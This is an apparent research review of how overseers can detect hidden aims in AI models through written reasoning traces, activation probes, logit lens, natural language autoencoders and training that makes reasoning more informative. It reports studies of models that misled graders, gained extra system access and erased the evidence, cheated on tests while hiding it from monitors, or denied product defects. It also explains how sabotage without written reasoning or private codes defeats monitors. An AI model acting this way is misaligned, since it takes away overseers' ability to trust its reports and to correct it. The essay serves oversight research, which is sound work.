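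*Why did my model do that* describes a model that turned whistleblower in 65% of runs. When the investigators removed references to surveillance from its situation, it never did so. When they gave it favourable material, it cited a legal review to strengthen the funding email it was writing. These results are better evidence of the model's motive than anything it wrote, because they show what its behaviour depended on.

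The company could test its purchasing agent in the same way by swapping the names on the offers. An agent whose aim is fast delivery will choose the offer with the shortest delivery time, whatever name is on it, while an agent whose aim is to help its developer will stay with Firm B and give new reasons for the choice. The test works even if the agent writes nothing about its aim, but somebody has to suspect the aim first. It also fails if the agent detects the purpose of the test and adjusts its choice.

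### What a clean trace is worth

A reasoning trace with no sign of misconduct is good evidence that the model behaved honestly only if misconduct would probably have left a sign. Misconduct usually left a sign in METR's experiment, where the detector was about 137 times as likely to clear an honest run as one in which the model had used a clue. Few overseers will have conditions this favourable.

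The following numbers are invented. An AI agent carries out 100,000 tasks and sabotages 1,000 of them, or 1%. When the agent reasons about the sabotage in writing, a monitor catches it 90% of the time. The monitor also mistakenly flags 5% of the 99,000 honest tasks and clears the other 94,050. Without that written reasoning, a sabotaged task's trace looks like honest work, so the monitor flags it 5% of the time too.

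| Share of sabotage that the agent decides on without writing | Sabotaged tasks that the monitor clears | Chance that a cleared task is sabotaged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.11% |
| Half | 525 | 0.56% |
| Nine tenths | 865 | 0.91% |
| All | 950 | 1.00% |

A clean trace cuts the risk to about a ninth of what it was if the agent always writes about its sabotage, but hardly changes the risk if the agent writes about only a tenth of it. The monitor's flags also become less useful when the agent writes about less of its sabotage, because the monitor catches less while the false alarms stay the same. About 15% of flagged tasks are real sabotage in the first row of the table, and fewer than 3% are in the third.

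As a model gets better at reasoning without writing, it can move further down this table. It may still write out its reasoning from habit, as most of the models did with hints they could have solved silently. But researchers have measured that habit mainly on harmless hints, and an overseer who doesn't know whether it extends to sabotage can't safely assume the model belongs in the first row.

Reading more traces helps only if the model sometimes writes about its hidden aim. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance that a model has a hidden aim. If it has one, it is equally likely to be the kind that never writes about it or the kind that occasionally does. With the second kind, the monitor has a 10% chance of noticing in each task. Over 100 tasks, the monitor would almost certainly catch the second kind, since the chance of missing it every time is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about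 0.00003, but it could not catch the first. So 100 clean traces lower the chance of a hidden aim to about 0.5%, and no number of additional clean traces will lower it much further.

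## Whether reading activations can replace reading text

A model may never write about a hidden aim, but it still has to compute every token it produces. If an AI purchasing agent picks Firm B because the agent's developer owns the firm, something in its activations leads to that choice, even if its written reasoning mentions only delivery times. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to activity in the human brain and describes them as encoding the model's thoughts.

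Optimists argue that reading activations can replace reading text because the activations will always be there, and anyone who runs the model can record them, even if the model learns to do more without writing or a developer builds one that hardly writes at all. But it is hard to work out what the activations mean. A model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer for each token produces about 655 million numbers over a 1,000-token answer, with no labels to show which ones matter.

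### Probes

To train a probe, researchers need to know in advance what they are looking for. They might record a model's activations in 500 runs where it cheated and 500 where it didn't, then find a weight for each number in the activation that best separates the two groups. For a new activation *h*, the simplest kind of probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

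*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Here *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. With 8,192 numbers per activation, the probe has only 8,193 parameters, so running it on every token takes little compute.

The labels are much harder to get, because somebody has to know what the model intended in each example. A developer could instruct a model to fail a biology test on purpose and compare its activations with those from honest attempts. But the resulting probe might detect the instruction rather than the intention to fail, and would then miss a model that had decided to fail on its own.

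A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. Suppose the purchasing agent has read a document that names Firm B's owner. Its activations may represent the owner whether or not the ownership affects its choice, and a probe for ownership would give the same reading in both cases.

### Reading intermediate layers as words

The logit lens needs no training or labels. It takes the step that turns a model's last activation into token probabilities and applies it to an earlier layer. On the Euler question, it might show "76" in the middle layers and "osmium" near the end.

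Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, tried this on a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They trained it to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "Albany" becomes "Nyonal". The model still gave its answers in English. They asked it 50 questions with two intermediate steps. For example, to name the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, the model had to get from Sally Ride to California to Sacramento. It got 72% of the questions right.

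At layer 40 the lens produced mostly nonsense, but around layer 58 it often gave the English for the word the model was writing in cipher. Fang and Marks removed repeated words and uncertain tokens, which left fragments such as "figure out capital city state where US president 190 was born". A small language model turned these into readable paragraphs that matched much of the original reasoning, without being given the cipher.

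Fang and Marks also recorded the model's activations for names such as "Sally Ride" in plain text and looked for similar activations in the encoded reasoning. The match was clearest at about layer 20, well before the layers where the lens worked well. The model evidently represented the person before it chose a word, so one method can detect something another misses at the same layer.

The experiment is good evidence that garbled writing can still be readable, but weaker evidence about reasoning that a model doesn't write down. The model still spelled out each step, and the lens recovered the word it was working on. The model was also trained on translations of its own English reasoning, and the training changed it only slightly. Fang and Marks warn that this kind of training may have kept English in the middle layers, and that a code that emerged during reinforcement learning might not correspond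 to English as closely.

Looped models may be harder to read. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) used the logit lens and a related method to look for intermediate results in a depth-recurrent transformer doing arithmetic. It reports only limited evidence of readable steps, and the results depended heavily on the layer and the decoding method. When two methods disagree and the model has written nothing, an overseer has little basis for choosing between them.

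The lens also returns only single tokens. It might produce "Firm" or "owner", but no token means "choose this firm because of its owner".

### Tracing what led to an answer

Researchers who want to find out which part of a computation led to an answer first need units that are easier to interpret than raw numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks each activation into a small number of active "features" from a large learned dictionary. Someone then labels each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly. An attribution graph estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular answer. For the Euler question, a good graph would show features for Euler and his death contributing to a feature for 76, which in turn contributes to "osmium".

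*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses such a graph to explain an apparently dishonest answer from Claude Opus 4.6. A user had asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately.

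The graph showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, before it called the tool. That feature outweighed one for numbers ending in 92, which came from the tool's output. The model had apparently worked out the answer in its activations and relied on it. This explanation is close to what an overseer needs, because it identifies a cause and makes it less likely that the model was planning to deceive the user.

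But the graph explained only one answer, and making graphs for thousands of answers would take a lot of resources. The method also depends on the dictionary, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders can have unpredictable gaps, so a graph could leave out the feature that mattered most.

### Asking another model about the activations

Another approach is to train a language model to answer questions about activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes such a model, called an activation oracle, as a lightly fine-tuned copy of the monitored model. The oracle's prompt contains activations and a question in ordinary language.

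Researchers train the oracle on cases where they know the answer from the context. For instance, they might instruct a model to bring up quantum mechanics, record its activations before it mentions the topic, and train the oracle to say what the model is about to discuss. They can then ask the oracle a question they have no labels for, such as whether a model thinks it is being tested, and hope that the training carries over.

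Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording of a question moved the scores by about 10% either way. In a test involving a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle confidently gave an irrelevant explanation about making brand names memorable. An oracle can also pick up a possible answer from the question itself. If an investigator asks whether the purchasing agent favours its developer, an oracle that can't find the answer in the activations may still produce a plausible one. The team used a minimal training recipe, so better oracles may be more reliable.

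### Turning activations into text and back

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, need neither labels nor questions. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains, ordinary English takes the place of a sparse autoencoder's learned dictionary. The method uses two modified copies of the monitored model:

1. The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it, up to about 500 tokens long.
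2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close to the original, and the reconstructor learns from the same examples.

Before this, both copies train on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. Without that initial training, the verbaliser produces nonsense.

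Researchers measure the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder gives 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Anthropic's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. A description that leaves out important information should make the reconstruction worse, so training favours descriptions that include it, even if no investigator thought to ask about it.

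However, this training doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code that looked like English. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

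A bigger problem is that the descriptions often made false claims about the input text, and the rate stayed about the same throughout training. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that wasn't in the passage. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

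Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could establish these patterns because they had the text to compare the claims with. Claims about what the model was thinking can't be checked in a similar way, and they might be less reliable. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it may add its own inferences. If an activation contains enough information to identify a mathematics problem and its answer, the verbaliser could supply sensible working that the monitored model never did.

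Some of what a model computes may also be impossible to put into words. A July 2026 paper found that Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on and reason with, and a much larger amount of automatic processing, according to a summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread* feed of Anthropic's interpretability research. A verbaliser might describe those representations well but miss much of the automatic processing.

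The method also takes a lot of compute. Describing one activation takes 500 tokens, so describing one at each position of a 10,000-token transcript takes five million, which is around the practical limit. Agent transcripts can be far longer than 10,000 tokens, so investigators have to choose which parts to examine.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tried averaging activations over several tokens before describing them, to reduce the number of descriptions needed. This made it easier to detect when a model had invented information, because the evidence was spread over all the tokens of the invention. But it made secret words harder to find in models trained to hide them, because that evidence was concentrated at the start of the model's reply. An investigator who doesn't know what a model is hiding won't know how many tokens to average over.

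### What developers have found

Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders in its audits of new models. One test checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him, and its written reasoning showed no suspicion that the situation was artificial. But an autoencoder's description of its activations included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

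To see how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined 50 random tokens from each transcript in 16 evaluations and counted a transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. The share of transcripts counted was above 5% in ten evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

The researchers couldn't check what the model really believed, so they changed things that ought to affect its suspicion. Making the prompts more realistic generally lowered the number of transcripts counted as showing suspicion. Strengthening the model's internal representation of being tested raised that number, and weakening it had the opposite effect. This is fairly good evidence that the descriptions track something real, though a share of 20% of transcripts doesn't mean that the model is 20% sure it is being tested.

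In the blackmail test as a whole, Opus 4.6 wrote about its suspicion in more transcripts than the descriptions revealed it, partly because the descriptions sampled only 50 tokens of a long response. But even descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. A developer that relied on these descriptions instead of reading the text would have missed some of what the model openly wrote.

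Sampling many tokens also produces false alarms. If each description had a 0.1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, about 5% of transcripts with 50 descriptions each would contain at least one false mention (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). In ordinary coding work, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. At that rate, someone overseeing 100,000 tasks would have to investigate 4,000 transcripts, nearly all of which could be innocent.

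Other audits found behaviour closer to misconduct. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that forbade macros, then set a variable stating that it had used none. According to descriptions of its activations, the variable was a way to mislead a grader. Bazzani and Mossing report that an early version of the model found a way to gain extra access to a computer system, then removed the evidence. According to the descriptions, the clean-up was an attempt to avoid detection. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used such descriptions to find cases where the model seemed to be thinking about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned.

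These cases are useful warnings, but the misconduct was visible in the model's actions. The activations mainly added an account of the motive, and nobody had an independent record to check it against. The arithmetic case shows how much depends on interpretation. The descriptions of that transcript mentioned deception only at the token where Opus 4.6 gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive anyone, but they might have concluded the opposite if they had examined only that token.

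### Models that reason in hidden steps

Activation methods would matter most for models that replace written reasoning with hidden steps, as Coconut does. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, studied four versions of a Llama model with one billion parameters. One answered immediately and one wrote out its steps. The other two, CODI and SIM-CoT, reasoned in hidden steps learned from written ones. SIM-CoT also had a decoder trained to turn each hidden step back into the written step it replaced.

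Ferreira and colleagues added a user's guess to each question and tested whether a monitor could tell when the guess had changed the model's answer. The guess was always correct. If it had been wrong, a monitor could have detected its influence just by checking whether the model repeated it. Some models made little use of the guesses at first, so the researchers trained all of them to rely on the guesses more.

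They scored each monitor by how often it rated a random case in which the guess changed the answer above a random case in which it didn't. A monitor that rates cases at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

A probe on the activations at the answer was the best monitor for most models and tasks. On mathematics problems, monitors that read the written steps also did well, because a model that copied the user's guess often wrote steps that led to a different number. The answer contradicted the last written step in 79% of cases where the guess had changed the answer, and in 4% of other cases.

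For the two models with hidden steps, Ferreira and colleagues used the logit lens to turn those steps into text. On mathematics, this let a text monitor do about as well as it did with written reasoning. SIM-CoT's own decoder didn't help, even though it was trained on the written steps.

Text was much less helpful on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, where a model can write a plausible argument for whichever answer the user suggested. When the researchers took cases where the model had copied the user's answer and replaced its reasoning with reasoning from unrelated questions, a text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82, so the monitor evidently relied on a visible mismatch. The decoded hidden steps were hardly informative, because SIM-CoT's decoder gave nearly the same phrase about "people" for every step.

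The researchers then tried the monitors on new sets of questions that they hadn't used for training:

| Model | Probe, new mathematics | Text monitor, new mathematics | Probe, new everyday questions | Text monitor, new everyday questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers immediately | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Writes its steps | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| CODI | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
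| SIM-CoT | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

For CODI and SIM-CoT, the text monitor read the output of the logit lens. On mathematics, the probes scored at most 0.05 lower than on the original questions. On everyday questions, CODI's probe dropped by 0.17 and SIM-CoT's dropped by 0.25, to barely better than guessing.

Hidden reasoning therefore didn't always conceal the guess's influence. But the probe relied mostly on the answer token and worked just as well on the model that did no reasoning before answering, so it probably detected that the model had copied an answer rather than reconstructing any hidden reasoning. A model that works through a long plan in hidden steps might leave no such sign at the end.

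The labels were also unusually easy to produce, because the researchers could run each question with and without the guess. An overseer who suspects that something is influencing a model's answers can likewise run questions with and without it, and a probe trained on the results could then check later answers with little effort. But Ferreira and colleagues cite work in which attackers found ways to evade probes, so a probe that works now may stop working if training rewards a model for evading it.

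### Whether the readings explain behaviour

An overseer wants to know what a model would have done in different circumstances, such as whether the purchasing agent would still have picked Firm B if another company owned it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading activations helps answer such questions.

The researchers began by collecting odd behaviour from ordinary conversations and finding changes to the prompt that stopped it. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts to explain a function that picks random numbers. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30 attempts. Evidently, the names had misled the model and it hadn't followed the arithmetic.

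Claude Opus 4.8 then read such conversations and predicted whether a proposed change would alter the behaviour. In some runs it could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three improved its predictions. The result was the same for two monitored models, and it did not change when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night looking for better ways to use the tools, but it found none.

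The tools' output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but hardly ever connected the two. Among the changes that affected behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. For the purchasing agent, a description might mention Firm B's owner and its fast delivery, and the investigator still wouldn't know which one determined the agent's choice.

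Bazzani and Mossing found a similar weakness when they used descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They gave the autoencoder activations from several layers and earlier tokens, and briefly penalised false claims. These changes helped on most of their tests, but not on this one. Training beyond the first 100 rounds didn't help either. One possible reason is that activations contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

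Longer training even made some descriptions less useful. When Qwen3-8B answered mathematics problems immediately, the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method as training went on, although the reconstructions kept improving. This may be because quoting the problem helps much more with rebuilding the activation than naming the method does. Penalising false claims throughout training reduced mistakes, but mainly by making the descriptions vaguer.

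Supporters often say that these tools are meant to suggest explanations, which investigators can then test in other ways. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions of its activations suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training data in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. Karvonen and colleagues reply that Opus could guess the cause in each of the published cases from a description of the behaviour alone. The tools may still save time, but those cases don't show that the tools find explanations nobody would have thought of.

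The negative result also may not apply where developers most want activation methods. Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviour that a change to the prompt could explain, and the methods might work better in cases where no such change is available. But Karvonen and colleagues consider failure on the easier questions a bad sign for the harder ones. They also observe that Anthropic mostly hedges its findings from these tools in the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5. That caution seems right. Activation readings can add to what an overseer learns from written reasoning, but current methods would be a poor replacement for it.

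### What would count as validation

The most direct test is to plant an aim in a model and see whether auditors can find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. The model had learned about 52 such flaws from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. One was that the scoring system supposedly preferred recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the flaws and conceal the reason.

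An automated auditor with a natural language autoencoder could trace the behaviour to the model's knowledge of these flaws, even without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The natural language autoencoder had to read the right layer, because versions trained on a later layer often produced text that mentioned individual flaws but not the general idea behind them.

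Planted aims can make a method look better than it is. Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow training often leaves a concept in the activations that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor only has to look for something out of place. A reference to an Oxford study stands out in a conversation about omelettes, but a reference to Firm B would not stand out in a purchasing decision where Firm B is one of the options. A better test would plant aims that concern things already in the prompt, use several training methods, and include models with no hidden aim, so that it measures false alarms as well as missed aims.

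Validation should also include changing the activations, to show that the model uses what a method has found. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took a description of its activations, changed "reward" to "penalty", and had the reconstructor turn both versions back into activations. They then added the difference to the model's own activations at one token. The model gave odd numbers more often after this change than after a random one. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the better choice, so the description had probably captured a belief that influenced the answer.

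Even this evidence has weaknesses. The model's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. In a similar experiment, they tried to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and succeeded only about half the time. To test the purchasing agent, an investigator could weaken its representation of Firm B's owner and see whether it chose the firm less often. A random change of the same size should have less effect, and the agent should still compare delivery times correctly.

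Finally, a method has to work on models that its designers didn't use to develop it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an autoencoder made for one model could reconstruct the activations of lightly fine-tuned versions with little loss. A developer could therefore keep using the same autoencoder through minor updates, but good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that its descriptions of the updated model's motives are true.

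A model with new pretraining or a looped architecture is a much harder test, and written reasoning is also most likely to decline in such a model. The model's layers may represent things differently, so the developer would have to train a new autoencoder and repeat the validation. Ideally, one team would fix the method and its alarm threshold, and another would then plant aims in the new model without telling the first team what they were. If the first team couldn't find those aims, a reading that showed nothing suspicious would be weak evidence that the model had no aims of its own.

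## Whether developers can keep reasoning readable

Activation methods can't yet replace written reasoning, so developers have good reason to keep the text informative for as long as they can. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider monitorability when deciding how to train and design models. Researchers and companies have since proposed more specific measures, including training models to write more revealing reasoning and limiting how capable base models may be.

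### Leaving the reasoning alone

The simplest way to keep reasoning readable is to avoid rewarding or penalizing a model for what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI argues that a reasoning model trained this way learns to treat its chain of thought as a private space, where it can write anything without being penalized.

Companies have broken this rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes OpenAI's disclosure that automated graders could see the reasoning during some of the training of its recent models. Anthropic has made the same mistake, including with Mythos and Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences, but could assess it only because OpenAI had shared the evidence.

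Even a developer that trains a model only on its answers, and not on its reasoning, can damage the reasoning, because a model that learns to give safe-looking answers can learn to make its reasoning look safe too. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* demonstrates this and offers two remedies, but avoiding this damage doesn't make the reasoning more informative than it already is.

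### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proposes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning helps predict its output. An alternative is to reward the model whenever a monitor judges it correctly, but earlier attempts at this brought small and inconsistent gains. That method also requires examples of misconduct, and developers can't collect examples of misconduct that nobody has thought of.

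Their objective is based on conditional mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt. They estimate it as follows:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same prompt, each with its own reasoning and output.
2. For each output, the researchers calculate how probable it is after its own reasoning and after the reasoning from every other attempt.
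3. The reward is ln(probability after its own reasoning / average probability over all the attempts), divided by the number of tokens in the output.

Suppose a purchasing agent makes four attempts, and one ends with the single token "B". If "B" has a probability of 0.9 after that attempt's reasoning and 0.3 after the reasoning in each of the other three, the average is 0.45 and the reward is ln(0.9/0.45) = ln 2, or about 0.69. If that attempt's reasoning contains only a reminder to compare the offers carefully, "B" is about as probable after any of the four, and the reward is close to zero.

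The reward is also close to zero if all four attempts argue clearly for Firm B and choose it, because swapping reasoning among them makes no difference. So the objective does little to make an agent explain a choice it makes every time, even though an overseer would want to find a consistent bias. Longer outputs, such as programs, vary more and so provide more training signal.

Anwar and colleagues made two additions to this basic reward. They capped it at the 75th percentile of each group, so that training improves the less informative traces instead of refining the best ones. They also added a penalty to stop the model from earning the reward with a private code, such as starting its reasoning with "Well" whenever it is about to choose Firm B. The penalty applies if the model begins to respond differently from the original model to the same piece of reasoning. "Well" did not lead the original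 model to choose Firm B, so using it to signal that choice incurs the penalty.

The model can still change which reasoning it writes. It may reveal a strategy it used to hide, or adopt different reasoning that leads to better behaviour.

### Results on three damaged models

The researchers tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative. The first was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that they had trained to reason briefly. A language model rated how complete and understandable GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning was, on a scale from 0 to 4. On graduate-level science questions, this training had lowered the rating from 3.79 to 3.48. The method recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. On AIME mathematics problems, it recovered only 24% of the loss. A simple reward for longer reasoning was competitive here, so this is the weakest evidence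 for the method.

The second was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, which had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide the cheating from a monitor. The third was another copy of GPT-OSS-120B. Its developers had fine-tuned it on documents that taught it to deny product defects to customers. The documents also described a monitor that would have the model shut down if its reasoning revealed this behavior.

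| Model | Share of cases with misconduct | Share of misconduct that the monitor caught | Missed misconduct per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, before | 86.3% | 1.4% | 851 |
| Programming, after | 26.6% | 37.4% | 167 |
| Customer support, before | 55.6% | 39.5% | 336 |
| Customer support, after | 24.5% | 93.1% | 17 |

On the programming tests, the monitor wrongly flagged 3.9% of the programs without cheating, up from 2.9%. It still caught only 3.9% of the cheating by a model rewarded just for writing equally long reasoning. Without the penalty on private codes, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating but wrongly flagged 20.1% of the programs without cheating.

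Most of the improvement on the programming tests came from less frequent cheating. If the model had cheated as often as before but the monitor had caught 37.4% of it, about 540 cases per 1,000 would have gone undetected. If the cheating had become rarer but no easier to catch, about 262 would have. The drop in cheating is welcome, but a monitor would still miss most of what remains.

### Whether the extra text does any work

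A model could satisfy this objective by writing text that predicts its answer but plays no part in producing it. The simplest way is to copy the answer into the reasoning. When Anwar and colleagues removed the copies they could detect, their monitors did almost as well.

They also cut reasoning off at successive points to find passages that changed the probability of the model's eventual answer. On a set of ethical questions, the average trace grew from 33 sentences to 61. The share of traces with at least one such passage rose from 15% to 18%, which could easily be chance. The passages became less frequent relative to the length of the text, so much of the added writing evidently had little effect on the answer. On science questions, the model that had learned to reason briefly produced more of these passages as its traces grew, at least in proportion to the added text, though the margins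 of error were again wide.

Padding can't explain all of the gains, because in tests with harmful requests, another model wrote less after the training but monitors got better at predicting whether it would comply. On one benchmark, a monitor's average accuracy on safe and unsafe responses rose from 63.8% to 74.6%. Although the reasoning's influence on the responses didn't measurably increase, the reasoning less often contained a plan to comply that the model didn't carry out.

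Predicting what a model will do is easier than learning why. If the purchasing agent silently prefers its developer's firm but writes that delivery time matters most, its reasoning predicts the choice of Firm B very well and earns a high reward. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, an earlier paper by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), concludes that monitoring requires some mutual information between reasoning and output, but that this is not sufficient.

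The new training didn't meaningfully increase GPT-OSS-120B's control over its reasoning, which matters because a model could use that control to evade a monitor. But nobody has tested whether the gains persist after further training or under deliberate attempts at evasion. Scoring every output against every trace would also require a lot of compute for agents that take many actions.

### Designs that leave less room for hidden work

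Developers could instead limit how much a model computes before each token, for example by using small models that reason at length. Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. Karthik, Liza and Mariia, in *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, doubt that such models could compete with large ones. They argue that reinforcement learning improves models much less efficiently than pretraining does, so a small model would need far more training to match a large one. Some steps, such as recalling a fact, also take much less computation inside a forward pass than in writing.

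One proposal is to let a model use all its layers when a token is hard to predict but stop early when it is easy. In "Euler was born in Basel in April 1707", the second "in" takes almost no computation to predict. An ordinary model still runs every layer at that position and can use the spare ones to prepare something it will need later, which it couldn't do if it stopped early.

Karthik and colleagues added a small component after every fifth layer of a 28-layer DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. It gives the probability that the model should stop there and choose a token. To train it, they compared the prediction available at each layer with the final one and encouraged stopping where the two were already close. GPT-5 then judged the coherence of the model's answers to 50 GSM8K problems:

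| Setting | Tokens that stopped early | Layers saved on average | Coherence out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 8.9 |
| Cautious | 37% | 4.6% | 8.5 |
| Standard | 47% | 6.4% | 7.5 |
| Aggressive | 59% | 22.4% | 1.1 |

At the standard setting, the model still ran an average of about 26 of its 28 layers per token. Its opaque serial depth stayed the same because that measure counts the longest path, and the model could still run all 28 layers on any token. The aggressive setting skipped more layers but left the model barely coherent.

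Karthik and colleagues hope that the savings will make the method attractive to developers. But writing about 7% more text would use up the 6.4% saving, and a model that moved much of its reasoning into writing would probably need more than that. They also planned a second stage to push reasoning into the text, in which reinforcement learning would reward the model for stopping even earlier. They had only early results from this stage, so the experiment doesn't yet show that it does this. They acknowledge that the model might write filler that resembles reasoning to gain computing time, and they propose replacing parts of the text to check whether the answer depends on them.

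### What developers could disclose

Outsiders could judge how much a developer's written reasoning is worth if they had a few measurements:

| Measurement | What it would tell outsiders | What it would miss | What developers publish now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque serial depth | How far a design lets a model reason between readable steps | Whether the text is legible, and how well the model uses its depth | OpenAI has compared its models' depth with GPT-4's but given no figure |
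| No-CoT capability | What the model can do without writing | Whether it leaves reasoning out when nobody asks it to | OpenAI has published time horizons |
| Perplexity | How well the base model predicts text | Gains from later training | OpenAI has published scores since GPT-3.5, and Anthropic since Claude 1 |
| No-CoT capability at each level of perplexity | Whether silent reasoning has grown more than better prediction would explain | What caused any excess | OpenAI has published this relationship |

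Of these figures, only serial depth is available before training. The others become available once a model exists and the company wants to use it. Redwood Research would also like companies to disclose when they train a model on the output of a much deeper one, because the shallower model might pick up skills it couldn't have developed itself, such as hiding messages in ordinary text.

The last row of the table lists what draganover wants every frontier developer to publish. Suppose a company's earlier models had horizons of 4 and 8 minutes at losses of 0.85 and 0.80. A new model with a loss of 0.75 might then reach about 16 minutes. If it reached 40 minutes, the company would have to explain the difference, perhaps by a change in architecture. Three points would be weak evidence of a trend, but without them outsiders would see only a long horizon and have to guess whether better pretraining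 explained it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks disclosure should come before audits. Companies don't yet make standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Publishing the underlying evidence would let more people work out what the standards should be, but it also shows competitors how far a company has got. OpenAI published its perplexity figures despite this, and Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to follow. Anthropic did so four days later.

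### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

Disclosure doesn't oblige developers to stop. When Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity scores in November 2026, he also proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors (quoted in full in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

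Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity falls to between about 0.68 and 0.70, which is a perplexity of about 2. He doesn't know what the capabilities will be, and he expects auditing to get harder at the same time.

Developers might have little time to react. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that OpenAI's log-perplexity has been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. At that rate, a company would pass through the whole window in under seven weeks, compared with about eleven months at the earlier rate of 0.022 a year.

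Such a limit would directly address one cause of the decline in written reasoning, because models with lower perplexity tend to be more capable without a chain of thought. It would also account for efficiency gains that a limit on computing power would miss. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, has said the company trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ operations each, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

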